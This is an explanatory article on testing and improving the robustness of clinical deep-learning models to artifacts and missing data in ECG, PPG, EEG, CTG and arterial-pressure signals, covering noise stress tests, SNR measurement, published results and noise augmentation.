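# Robustness of clinical deep-learning models to artifacts and missing data in medical sensor signals, and how to test it

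## Medical sensor signals, what goes wrong with them, and how robustness is measured

A medical sensor signal is a series of measurements that a device takes from a patient's body, often hundreds of times a second, such as the voltage between two points on the chest or the light reflected from the skin of the wrist. Clinicians have interpreted these signals by eye since the early twentieth century, and deep-learning models now interpret them too. A deep-learning model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers tune on labeled examples until the program's outputs match the labels. Developers trained many of these models on clean recordings, but much of the data from hospital wards and wrist-worn devices is not clean. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when a recording has missing parts or contains artifacts, which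 are anything in the signal that does not come from the organ being measured.

### Five signals

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording lasts about ten seconds and uses ten electrodes, from which the machine computes twelve simultaneous traces, called leads, that show the heart from different angles. Each beat produces a small bump as the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a tall spike as the lower chambers activate (the QRS complex) and a rounded wave as the lower chambers recover (the T wave). The spacing of the spikes gives the rhythm, and the ST segment, between the spike and the T wave, can show a heart attack. The voltages are small, typically about 1 mV according to *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis*.

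In a photoplethysmogram (PPG) sensor, a diode shines light into the skin and a detector measures how much comes back or passes through. That amount changes with every pulse of blood. Pulse oximeters and smartwatches derive heart rate and blood oxygen from the PPG signal. *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025) lists measuring blood pressure and detecting sleep apnea among the uses still in development.

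The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, where voltages are a tenth of the ECG's or less. Neurologists use it mainly to look for epileptic seizures, and also to assess sleep, coma and depth of anesthesia.

The cardiotocogram (CTG) shows a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions. The usual heart rate sensor is an ultrasound transducer on the mother's abdomen that detects the movement of the fetal heart. The monitor computes the heart rate from the interval at which this signal repeats, so a model that takes the CTG as input usually gets only the computed rate, not the raw waveform. *FIGO consensus guidelines on intrapartum fetal monitoring* (Ayres-de-Campos, Spong and Chandraharan, 2015) sets the normal baseline at 110 to 160 beats per minute. Clinicians also look at how much the rate varies and at decelerations, which are drops of more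 than 15 beats per minute lasting more than 15 seconds. Some kinds of deceleration suggest that the fetus is short of oxygen.

Intensive-care staff measure arterial pressure invasively by placing a catheter in an artery. Fluid-filled tubing connects the catheter to a transducer, which records the pressure throughout each heartbeat. Staff read the peak (systolic), trough (diastolic) and mean pressures from this recording. Doctors use these values to decide, for example, when to start drugs that constrict the blood vessels (Bertrand, Goury and colleagues, 2025, *Applied physiology at the bedside*).

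### The faults

A simple frequency filter can remove an artifact only if the artifact occupies different frequencies from the signal, so some ECG artifacts are easier to filter out than others. Mains interference is a ripple at 50 or 60 Hz that the cables and the patient's body pick up from the power supply. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* notes that it distorts the P, Q, S and T peaks, but engineers know its frequency in advance and can filter most of it out. Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace. Breathing alone shifts the baseline by about 15% of the ECG's height, at 0.15 to 0.3 Hz, and severe wander can bend the ST segment enough to falsely suggest a heart attack.

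Electrode motion is harder to filter out. Stretching the skin under an electrode changes its electrical impedance and produces large swings at 1 to 10 Hz, which *A Human ECG Identification System Based on Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* describes as overlapping considerably with the heartbeat signal. Muscle activity also overlaps with the QRS complex. Matthias and Indrakumar, in *Electrocardiogram artifact caused by rigors mimicking narrow complex tachycardia*, report a patient whose shivering produced a trace that looked like an abnormally fast heart rhythm.

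Motion is the main problem for PPG too. *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* reports that body movements fall between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which includes the pulse's range of 1 to 4 Hz. Wrist devices have overestimated heart rate during walking and underestimated it during typing. According to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, this is likely because the software measured the rhythm of the movement instead of the heartbeat.

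Blinks are the most common artifact in EEG. The front of the eye is positively charged relative to the forehead, and the eyelid connects the two electrically as it slides down. *Combining EEG and eye tracking* reports that the resulting deflection appears mostly at the frontal electrodes. According to *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, eye movements occupy roughly 3 to 15 Hz, a range that includes the theta and alpha rhythms neurologists want to see.

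Errors in arterial-line signals usually come from the fluid-filled line itself. A clot or an air bubble flattens the pressure wave, so the systolic value reads too low and the diastolic too high. Tubing that is too long or too elastic makes the wave oscillate, which has the opposite effect. *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models* (Li, Mark and Clifford, 2009) describes six recurring artifact shapes found in a large intensive-care database. One is a rapid rise to a ceiling, probably from staff flushing the line, and another is a sudden fall, probably from an arm movement that pinches it. The suggested causes are informed guesses based on conversations with clinical staff.

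A CTG monitor can compute the wrong fetal heart rate by counting every beat twice or only every other beat. Doubling makes a rate that has fallen to 70 appear as a normal 140, and halving makes a healthy 140 look like an emergency. The transducer may also pick up the mother's pulse. Wong, Albert and Jones (2025), in *CleanCTG*, had clinicians annotate 10,190 minutes of recordings from before labor at an Oxford hospital. The mother's rate appeared in 6.6% of the minutes, isolated spikes in 4.0%, doubling in 0.23% and halving in 0.09%. Monitors pick up the mother's rate more often during labor. It took up 1.2% of the total time in the Oxford recordings, while Boudet, Houzé de l'Aulnoit and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Deep Learning to Detect the Maternal Heart Rate*, cite 6.2% for recordings during delivery.

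Missing data was the most frequent fault in the Oxford recordings. A quarter of the minutes contained a gap, and gaps made up 5.4% of the time. Signal dropout, when the sensor delivers nothing usable (not the training technique of the same name), usually shows as a flat line, but it can be less obvious. Boudet and colleagues found that their Philips monitors sometimes repeated the last heart rate for up to 30 seconds before showing a gap, so they treated any run of more than 12 identical samples, about three seconds, as missing. Wearables have a similar problem when a wireless link fails. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026), in *From Biosignals to Bedside*, warn that old samples can fill a window after a dropout and bias the model's result.

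Whole leads also go missing, and in the ECG the damage depends on which electrode comes loose. A detached chest electrode removes only one lead. A detached left-arm electrode corrupts every lead except lead II, which is measured between the right arm and the left leg. The six chest leads are affected because the machine measures them against an average of both arms and the left leg.

### Masking and mimicry

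An artifact that mimics disease can lead to unnecessary treatment. Ul Haiy, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Tremor Artifact Presenting as Pseudo-Ventricular Tachycardia*, describe a 47-year-old hospital patient whose monitor showed up to 240 beats per minute in a pattern typical of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm of the lower chambers. Staff called an emergency team and gave her intravenous magnesium, but her pulse was 93 and her blood pressure was normal. She had a tremor, and on review the normal QRS spikes were visible inside the false waveform. Aboulmaaty (2026), in *When the ECG Misleads*, describes a worse case, in which doctors mistook signal interference on a portable recorder for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, and treated it with catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue.

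When an artifact masks disease, the harm is harder to notice. In *Unrecognized maternal heart rate artefact in cases of perinatal mortality*, Kiely, Oppenheimer and Dornan (2019) reviewed ten years of death reports to the US Food and Drug Administration involving CTG monitors. They judged that the mother's heart rate had probably been mistaken for the baby's in 47 of 117 reports. In 14 of those, the baby died during labor or after birth, once monitoring had begun, so the false trace may have hidden distress while there was still time to act. In some cases the monitor had repeatedly warned that the two rates coincided, and staff had silenced or overlooked the warnings. The review establishes that this error happens but not how often, because it relied on the wording of the reports and the number of unreported cases is unknown.

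The same artifact can mimic an abnormality in one patient and mask one in another. Boudet and colleagues point out that when a fetal heart rate trace switches to the mother's slower rate, the change looks like a deceleration, but if the mother's heart is racing, the trace can pass for that of a normal fetus for an hour. A test that reports only false alarms or only missed abnormalities will therefore overlook some of the artifact's effects.

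### What a deep network does with a window of signal

A network takes in the signal in windows of fixed length. *Reducing the Complexity of Deep Learning Models for EEG Analysis* (Shayestehroodi, Zilouchian Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) compares seizure detectors that take four seconds of EEG from 20 channels at 200 samples a second, or a grid of 16,000 numbers. The early layers of the paper's preferred model slide short filters along each channel. A filter is a small set of weights whose output is large wherever the signal has the shape those weights describe, such as a sharp upward edge. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to longer and more complicated shapes. Another layer combines their outputs in order of time, and the last layers turn the result into a single score for "seizure".

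During training, each score is compared with the correct label, and every weight is moved slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If every training window is clean, the weights are never adjusted to stop the network from responding to a tremor. A filter that has learned to respond to broad, rapid waves because they mark ventricular tachycardia will also respond to those produced by a shaking arm. The network will still produce a score, because it has no output for "unreadable" unless the developers build one in.

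Gaps cause a related difficulty because a network needs a number in every cell of its input grid. Boudet and colleagues rescaled heart rates by subtracting 120 and dividing by 60, and put a zero wherever the signal was missing. On that scale, zero also means 120 beats per minute, a healthy fetal rate. To distinguish the two, they added an input channel, called a missingness mask, that holds 1 where the monitor delivered a value and 0 where it did not.

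Training a model on recordings that contain artifacts does not guarantee that it will work reliably, because it can learn to use any feature that predicts the label, including the artifacts. In *Robust features for the automatic identification of autism spectrum disorder in children*, classifiers simpler than deep networks appeared to detect autism from the EEG, but all of them performed at chance once the researchers removed the eye blinks. The classifiers had probably relied on blinking or something that went with it.

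### Measuring performance, and measuring noise

Take an invented test of 1,000 recordings, 100 of them from patients with the condition that the model is meant to find.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 90 | 45 |
| Model raises no alert | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients for whom the model raises an alert, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it raises no alert, 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 90 of 135, or 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which equals twice the correct alerts divided by the sum of twice the correct alerts, the false alerts and the missed patients: 180 / (180 + 45 + 10) = 0.77.

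If artifacts that mimic the disease cause false alerts on another 90 healthy recordings, specificity falls to 85% and F1 to 0.55. If artifacts that mask the disease instead cause the model to miss another 30 sick patients, sensitivity falls to 60% and F1 to 0.59. The F1 scores are similar even though the clinical consequences differ, which is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately. F1 also depends on how common the disease is. With the original sensitivity and specificity, but 100 sick patients among 10,000, it would be 0.26.

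All these counts depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. Lowering it detects more sick patients but also causes more false alerts for healthy ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random sick case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

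Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it is a risky measure of robustness on its own. If an artifact lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC do not change, but sick patients can fall below a fixed threshold. Wong and colleagues tested seven networks that detect artifacts in the CTG. On artificially corrupted recordings, all seven reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 and a sensitivity above 99%. On recordings annotated by clinicians, three of the networks had an AUROC of 0.91 but sensitivities of 54%, 61% and 69%, with specificities between 94% and 97%.

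The amount of noise needs a measure too. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise, where power is the average of the squared samples, and engineers usually give it in decibels:

SNR (dB) = 10 log10(signal power / noise power)

At 0 dB the signal and noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power, and at −6 dB the noise has about four times the power of the signal. Charlton and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of wrist PPG in people who were keeping still and found 18.6 dB lying down, 13.7 dB sitting with the arm in the lap and 9.0 dB standing with the arm hanging. The change in posture alone reduced the signal from about 72 times the power of the noise to about 8 times.

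SNR figures from different papers are often not comparable. Real recordings mix signal and noise, so researchers must estimate both, and they do it in different ways. *Intra-subject covariates of QT variability indices*, a study of ECG timing, filters the recording, treats whatever the filter removed as noise, and compares root-mean-square amplitudes rather than powers. An amplitude ratio of 10 is a power ratio of 100, or 20 dB, so a reader who mistakes it for a power ratio will calculate 10 dB. SNR also doesn't distinguish between types of noise. Mains hum that a filter can remove and electrode motion that looks like a heartbeat may have the same SNR but very different effects on a diagnosis. Researchers usually measure robustness with a corruption test, in which they add a known artifact to a good recording at a chosen SNR, or delete a chosen part of the recording, and measure how far sensitivity,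 specificity and AUROC fall. They don't have to estimate the noise because they add it themselves.

### Four responses

Developers have dealt with these faults in four ways. Some train on corrupted signals, reasoning that a model's weights change only in response to errors, so the training data should contain the artifacts that cause them. Others separate the signal from the interference before any diagnosis, on the grounds that a heartbeat and a tremor have different sources and that a clean trace is useful to any model or doctor. A third group builds models that work with missing data. They regard gaps as a normal part of monitoring and think it safer to tell the model that a value is absent than to make one up. The fourth approach is to check the quality of the signal, often with a score called a signal quality index, and to withhold a result when it is too poor. Charlton and colleagues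 note that later processing cannot always fully correct a bad recording. In that case, asking for a new one may serve the patient better than a guess.

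## What happens when artifacts are added to a clean-trained model's input

Corruption tests are older than deep learning. In 1984, Moody, Muldrow and Mark described one in *A noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors*, written for programs that find and classify heartbeats in long ECG recordings. Ordinary noisy recordings are poor tests for these programs because when an artifact hides the heartbeats, experts cannot be sure where they are either, so there is no reliable answer to check the program against. Moody and colleagues instead added noise to clean recordings that experts had already annotated. As PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* explains, the correct answers are then known even where the noise makes the trace unreadable. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings and software, still distributes the noise.

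The researchers recorded noise without heartbeats by using standard ECG equipment on physically active volunteers and placing the electrodes on the limbs, at points where the heart's signal did not show. From this noise they assembled three half-hour recordings, one mainly of baseline wander, one mainly of muscle activity and one mainly of electrode motion. Electrode motion causes ECG programs the most trouble because it can look like an extra heartbeat. The electrode-motion recording also contains a good deal of baseline wander and muscle activity, according to PhysioNet's *nst*, the manual for the program that adds the noise.

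The database also includes twelve ready-made test recordings, which combine two clean half-hour ECGs with electrode-motion noise at six signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs), from 24 dB down to −6 dB. The first five minutes of each recording are clean, and then two-minute noisy and clean segments alternate. Developers can use the clean segments to measure how quickly a program recovers from noise. They run the program at every SNR to find the lowest one at which its performance is still acceptable.

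PhysioNet lists the database among those that the American standards EC38 and EC57 require for testing ECG software. Researchers also add its three noise recordings to the ECGs they are studying. Soumma, Arefeen and Ghasemzadeh (2026), for example, added the electrode-motion recording to ECGs from treadmill runners and from heart patients, at six levels between 12 and −2 dB. This makes testing easy, but it also means many published results depend on the same ninety minutes of noise.

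### The procedure

A corruption test at a chosen SNR has six steps.

1. Take a clean recording whose correct label is known and run the model on it.
2. Draw a segment of the same length from a random point in the noise recording. If the two recordings have different sampling rates, convert the noise to the rate of the signal.
3. Subtract the mean from each and calculate the power of the signal, Ps, and of the noise, Pn.
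4. Multiply every noise sample by a = sqrt(Ps / (Pn × 10^(SNR/10))).
5. Add the scaled noise to the clean recording, sample by sample.
6. Run the same model, with its weights unchanged, on the result and compare its output with the original label.

The formula in step 4 follows from the definition of SNR. Scaling the noise by a factor a multiplies its power, Pn, by a². Setting 10 log10(Ps / (a² × Pn)) equal to the chosen SNR and solving for a gives the formula.

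Suppose the signal has a power of 0.04 mV² and the noise 0.01 mV². For a test at 10 dB, the noise's scaling factor a is the square root of 0.04 / (0.01 × 10), or about 0.63, which shrinks the noise. At 0 dB, a is the square root of 4, or 2, and at −6 dB it is about 4. The noise amplitude is therefore about six times larger at −6 dB than at 10 dB.

Researchers add artifacts to every recording in a test set, usually at several noise levels. PhysioNet advises starting from recordings that the program analyzes with few or no errors, so that any new errors must come from the added noise. This procedure assumes that an artifact adds to the signal, but a detached electrode replaces it, so researchers test missing channels by deleting data.

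### Why the same SNR can mean different amounts of noise

The formula works with any definition of signal power, and researchers use several. Soumma and colleagues average the squared samples of the whole recording. The *nst* program avoids this because an average over the whole ECG depends on heart rate. A heart beating 120 times a minute produces twice as many QRS spikes as one beating 60 times, which raises the average power without making each spike taller or easier to find. The program instead measures the heights of the first 300 normal QRS complexes, discards the largest and smallest 5%, averages the rest, squares the result and divides by 8. It measures the noise in one-second pieces and subtracts each piece's mean, so slow drift adds little to the measured noise.

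The two definitions can give quite different SNRs for the same noise. Suppose the ECG in the worked example has QRS complexes 1 mV tall. Its signal power is 0.04 mV² averaged over the whole recording but 0.125 mV² by the QRS method. Noise with a power of 0.04 mV² is then at 0 dB by the whole-recording method and about 5 dB by the QRS method. For a given SNR, the whole-recording method also adds stronger noise to recordings with a fast heart rate, so comparisons between fast and normal rhythms are not quite fair.

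PhysioNet acknowledges that the SNRs in the first edition of the test recordings did not follow the method stated in its documentation. When it recalculated them, the SNRs of the two channels of a single recording differed by 5 to 7 dB.

In *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma*, Pham, Keijzer and colleagues (2022) added noise to EEGs at a signal-to-noise ratio of "7.5 to 9.5", without giving a unit. If those are decibels, the signal had about six to nine times the power of the noise. If they are power ratios, the range is nearly the same, at 8.8 to 9.8 dB. But if they are amplitude ratios, the range is 17.5 to 19.6 dB, and the noise had roughly a tenth of the power it would have if the figures were decibels.

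### Three heart diagnoses from noisy ECGs

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured how the stress-test noise affects a clean-trained network. They used 2,678 twelve-lead ECGs from a public competition dataset: 976 from patients with atrial fibrillation, 918 normal, and 784 with ST depression, a lowering of the ST segment that can indicate several heart conditions. They filtered each recording to remove as much of its own noise as possible, then made four noisy versions of it, one with baseline wander, one with electrode motion, one with what they call motion artifact and one with all three combined. PhysioNet describes the recording they used for motion artifact as muscle activity, so that version is best understood as a test of muscle noise.

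They chose a random SNR between 5 and 10 dB for each recording, scaled the combined noise to match it, and applied the same scaling factor to the three separate noises. Only the combined noise was therefore certain to have an SNR in that range, so some of the difference between noise types may be a difference in strength.

Venton and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and replaced and retrained its final layers. Because the network takes images, they converted lead II of each ECG into two kinds of image. A scalogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. An attractor image plots the signal against delayed copies of itself, which preserves the shape of the waves but discards the heart rate. They trained and tested a separate network for each kind of image, using five-fold cross-validation so that each recording served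 once as test data. They measured performance with the F1 score, averaged across the three classes.

On clean recordings, the clean-trained networks had an F1 of 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractor images. On noisy recordings, their F1 fell by up to 0.18 according to the abstract and up to 0.2 according to the main text. Baseline wander lowered F1 by less than 0.04. Electrode motion, muscle noise and the combined noise each lowered it by about 0.1 with scalograms and about 0.2 with attractor images. Networks trained on the combined noise lost less than 0.05 when they classified clean recordings.

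Performance fell most on the normal class, but F1 alone does not show whether the noise mainly caused false alerts or missed disease. The starting scores were modest, partly because the networks used only lead II, where ST depression does not always appear, and partly because filtering may have altered the ST segment. Venton and colleagues warn against treating the exact scores as definitive, because retrained networks of this kind are very sensitive to training settings. The gap between the two directions is still large enough to take seriously.

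### Smaller losses

Some networks have lost much less. Pham and colleagues studied patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, about half of whom never wake up. They compared three models for predicting from the EEG whether a patient would recover well within six months. A logistic regression, which is a simple weighted formula, took two EEG measurements as input. A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, took nine. A convolutional neural network, a deep network built from layers of sliding filters, took the raw signal in ten-second pieces.

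They then corrupted the recordings by adding white noise (random noise equally strong at all frequencies), replacing up to three channels with zeros, or switching off the program that normally removes channels containing artifacts. Under every kind of corruption, the neural network's AUROC fell less than those of the other two models at both 12 and 24 hours after the cardiac arrest. Without corruption, its AUROC was 0.89 at 12 hours and 0.90 at 24.

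Pham and colleagues suggest that the simpler models are fragile because they average each measurement over all the channels, so one bad channel distorts the result, while a network can learn to ignore it. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the comparison was biased. The network needs a fixed number of channels, so the researchers left channels with artifacts in its input but removed those channels for the other two models. The network's training data therefore contained artifacts, so it was not strictly clean-trained. A separate program had also picked the five minutes with the fewest artifacts from each hour, so even the "uncleaned" recordings were probably cleaner than those from a bedside monitor.

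Doctors may withdraw life support if a poor outcome seems certain, so Pham and colleagues set the threshold for predicting a poor outcome at more than 99% specificity. But their robustness results consist of AUROC curves, which do not show whether noise pushed any patients who would have recovered across that threshold.

In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of corrupted input on a system that combines a language model with specialized ECG tools to label every heartbeat in a ten-second ECG. The labels are normal, supraventricular (an early beat from above the lower chambers), ventricular (an early beat from the lower chambers) and fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). To 400 segments containing 5,374 beats, they added either baseline wander or Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise gives every sample its own random error and looks like fuzz on the trace.

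The table gives two versions of F1. Micro-F1 pools all the beats, so normal beats dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the four classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| SNR | Gaussian noise, micro-F1 | Gaussian noise, macro-F1 | Baseline wander, micro-F1 | Baseline wander, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| 24 dB | 0.846 | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.563 |
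| 18 dB | 0.849 | 0.564 | 0.847 | 0.557 |
| 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.548 |
| 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.541 |

Baseline wander made almost no difference because the system first filters out slow drift. Gaussian noise did little harm down to 12 dB. At 6 dB, micro-F1 fell by only 0.03, but macro-F1 fell by 0.07. The score for normal beats fell slightly, from 0.916 to 0.899, while the score for ventricular beats fell from 0.848 to 0.755, and the two rarer classes also got worse. Micro-F1 alone therefore doesn't reflect most of the damage, which falls on the abnormal beats the system is meant to detect.

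This was also a fairly mild test. Li and colleagues did not use electrode motion, and they gave the system the heartbeat positions from the clean recording, even when the ECG was noisy, to separate the effect of a degraded waveform from the effect of misplaced heartbeats. They studied misplaced heartbeats in another experiment, with much worse results. When they inserted a false heartbeat between two real ones, F1 for the real supraventricular beats fell by 0.30, and the system gave 63% of the false beats an abnormal label. Shifting real supraventricular beats by 17 to 83 milliseconds lowered their score by 0.26. Electrode motion produces both kinds of error, so a full test with a loose electrode would probably have lowered the system's scores far more than the table shows.

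When a network estimates a continuous quantity, artifacts can increase its measurement error. *ArterialNet* (Huang, Jafari and Mortazavi, 2025) describes a network that reconstructs the arterial pressure waveform from signals such as PPG, to monitor blood pressure without a catheter. After the network was fine-tuned for each patient, its typical error on intensive-care recordings was 5.4 mmHg. The researchers then added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was half that of the waveform, times a multiplier. The estimates remained good with a multiplier of 0.1 but became very poor under heavy noise.

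At a multiplier of 0.1, the noise has 5% of the signal's standard deviation, so the signal has 400 times the power of the noise, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 26 dB. A multiplier of 1 would correspond to 6 dB. Noise at 26 dB is milder than the mildest level in the DeepArrhythmia test, 24 dB, which Li and colleagues describe as barely perceptible. It is also milder than the 18.6 dB that Charlton and colleagues measured at the wrists of people lying still, as far as the two figures are comparable. Passing a test at 26 dB is therefore weak evidence that the network would cope with a moving wrist.

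Huang and colleagues see the collapse as a good sign, because a network that had merely memorized typical pressure waves would have kept producing them whatever the input. The inference is reasonable, and staff can notice a wildly wrong reading more easily than a believable wrong one, but they still have no usable measurement of the patient's blood pressure.

### What decides the size of the loss

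Performance falls as noise becomes more severe, but not in proportion. DeepArrhythmia was almost unaffected at 24, 18 and 12 dB but clearly worse at 6 dB. A test at a single level can fall on either side of such a drop, so it is better to test at a series of levels, as in the 1984 design.

The type of noise can matter as much as the amount. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise*, Venton and Aston used the same 2,678 ECGs and the scalogram version of the network to test SNR ranges of 10 to 15 dB, 5 to 10 dB and 0 to 5 dB. They tested each range with noise from the stress test database and with noise that their own filter had removed from the hospital ECGs, scaled up to the same levels. Between the cleanest and the noisiest recordings, the clean-trained network's F1 fell by about 0.3 with the stress-test noise, ending near 0.5, but by only about 0.1 with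 the hospital noise.

Venton and Aston offer two explanations. The stress-test noise came from active volunteers and the hospital noise from ordinary hospital recordings, so the two may differ in ways that affect a network. The filter may also have left traces of hospital noise in the "clean" training recordings, which would mean the network was trained on some of it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a clean-trained model can do well on one kind of noise and badly on another at the same SNR, so a good result with Gaussian noise is no reason to expect one with electrode motion.

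The effect of artifacts depends on the task, because they damage some features of a signal more than others. In the DeepArrhythmia test, the intervals between heartbeats kept their clean values, and the system's recognition of normal beats, which can rely largely on regular timing, was hardly affected. Its recognition of ventricular beats, which relies on wave shape, suffered more. Similarly, Venton and colleagues found that performance fell about twice as much with attractor images, which consist entirely of wave shape, as with scalograms. They suggest this is because electrode motion and muscle noise may occupy different frequencies from the ones the network uses in a scalogram.

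The effect of an added artifact also depends on the original recordings. Soumma and colleagues added the same electrode-motion recording, at the same six levels, to two sets of ECGs and ran XQRS, a conventional heartbeat detector, on both. Its average heart-rate error was 3.9 beats per minute for 12 healthy young runners and 40 beats per minute for patients with diagnosed or suspected heart disease. The patients' ECGs already contained abnormal beats and noise, so the added artifact does not account for all of the tenfold difference. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that results from healthy volunteers will hold for patients.

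Training data is the factor that developers can change most easily, and it seems to account for most of the loss in Venton and colleagues' networks. With attractor images, the clean-trained network lost almost 0.2 under the combined noise. A network trained on the combined noise scored 0.65 on other recordings with the same kind of noise, 0.05 below the clean score of 0.70. The noisy recordings therefore still contained much of the diagnostic information, but the clean-trained network could not use it. With scalograms, the clean-trained network lost about 0.1 and the noise-trained network about 0.02. On these figures, roughly three-quarters or more of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test data, and the rest from information that the noise had hidden.

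That estimate probably makes the noise-trained networks look more robust than they are. Each ECG was at least eight seconds long, so the full set needed at least six hours of noise, but Venton and colleagues took all of it from the same half hour. On average, they used each stretch of noise at least about twelve times, in both training and test recordings, so a network could have learned to handle that half hour without learning to handle noise in general.

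## Training models on corrupted signals

The most direct way to fix a mismatch between training and test recordings is to add the artifacts to the training data. In this method, called noise augmentation, developers add noise to labeled recordings or delete parts of them, then train the network on the altered recordings with their original labels.

One practical advantage of training on corrupted signals is that it needs no separate cleaning step, which can introduce errors of its own. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the defibrillators that bystanders use in a cardiac arrest. The device must decide whether a shock can correct the patient's heart rhythm. Chest compressions create an artifact near 2 Hz that overlaps with ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that needs a shock. Current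 devices therefore ask rescuers to stop compressions during the analysis, and longer pauses are associated with lower survival. The team's earlier method reconstructed a clean ECG and then classified it. The reconstruction added organized-looking waves to recordings of asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity, and the classifier made more mistakes on them. The team therefore trained a classifier directly on ECGs mixed with compression artifacts.

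The second advantage is that people with poor signals still get a result. *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2023) cites a smartwatch screening study for atrial fibrillation that excluded 22% of participants because their signals were too poor. A network that can read poor signals could have kept many of these participants.

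### Why a fixed label teaches a network to ignore noise

If a developer trains a model on fifty copies of the same ECG, each with different added noise and all labeled "atrial fibrillation", the irregular heartbeat appears in every copy while the noise varies. A filter that responds to the noise raises the score for some copies and lowers it for others, even though the correct answer is the same. This response only adds error, so training weakens it.

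The simplest possible model shows this exactly. Let the score be a weighted sum of the samples, w·x, and let y be the correct answer. Add random noise n that averages zero and has nothing to do with the signal. Over many noisy copies, the average squared error is

average of (w·(x + n) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + variance of w·n

The first term is the error on the clean recording. The second measures how much the noise moves the score, and training on noisy copies reduces the sum of the two. If the noise lies between 3 and 12 Hz, the second term is large for weights that respond to those frequencies, so the model learns to rely less on that band. Training also pushes a deep network to rely less on the noisy frequencies, although a deep network is not a weighted sum.

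The formula also shows the method's weak points. If the evidence for a diagnosis lies in the same frequencies as the noise, the model has to give up some of it. The noise must also be unrelated to the label. If a developer added tremor only to the recordings of sick patients, the network would learn to treat tremor as a sign of disease, much as the autism classifiers seem to have learned from eye blinks. Finally, the noise must keep changing, or the network can memorize it. Lim and colleagues generated a new mixture every time a recording came up in training.

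### The operations

Developers either generate noise or record it. Generated noise is unlimited, and they can shape it to resemble a particular artifact. *A Comprehensive Inference-Time Augmentation Framework in Physiological Signals* (2026), on detecting atrial fibrillation from PPG, uses white noise as well as pink and brown noise, which are stronger at low frequencies, and violet noise, which is stronger at high ones. A filter can confine the noise to a chosen frequency band. Recorded noise has the bursts and irregular shapes of real movement, but there is less of it. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* describes adding the electrode-motion recording from the stress test database to clean heartbeats at 24, 12 and 6 dB.

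Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, added real baseline wander to their training data without using a noise database. Their model, xECG, is a foundation model, meaning a network that developers train once on a very large collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. In each training batch, they filtered out everything below 0.5 Hz from each ECG, shuffled these slow drifts, and added each one to a different patient's recording.

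xECG's training includes three other operations. Amplitude scaling multiplies the whole recording by one random number, because the contact between skin and electrode affects the height of the trace. Multiplicative jitter replaces each sample s(t) with s(t) × [1 + A × n(t)], where n(t) is Gaussian noise and A sets its strength, so the noise grows with the signal. Random lead removal sets each lead to zero with a fixed probability, sparing lead II so that at least one always remains. The network then has to find the same diagnosis in whichever leads are left.

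Time masking sets stretches of the signal to zero. In *Practical intelligent diagnostic algorithm for wearable 12-lead ECG via self-supervised learning* (2023), Lai, Tan and colleagues find the spike of each heartbeat and blank out the same part of every beat, so the network cannot depend on a single wave. They also convert the signal to frequencies, delete some at random and convert it back.

Altering a training signal can make its label wrong. *A Multi-Level Multiple Contrastive Learning Method for Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Atrial Fibrillation Detection* tests scaling factors from 0.1 to 5. Scaling preserves the rhythm, but a factor of 0.1 would shrink a 1 mV QRS complex to 0.1 mV, which a cardiologist would call abnormally low. Amplitude also matters in defibrillators. Lim and colleagues rescale every segment to the same height, which makes the faint noise in asystole look like ventricular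 fibrillation. When they gave the network the original amplitude as an extra input, its specificity for asystole rose from 63.5% to 89.3%.

Lai and colleagues cut out a piece of the ECG and stretch it to the original length, which slows the apparent heart rate. Their labels include sinus tachycardia and sinus bradycardia, which are defined by a fast and a slow heart rate, so the operation can make a label false. *Data Augmentation for Electrocardiogram Classification with Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses an operation that turns the trace upside down. This inverts the T wave, which can be a sign of disease.

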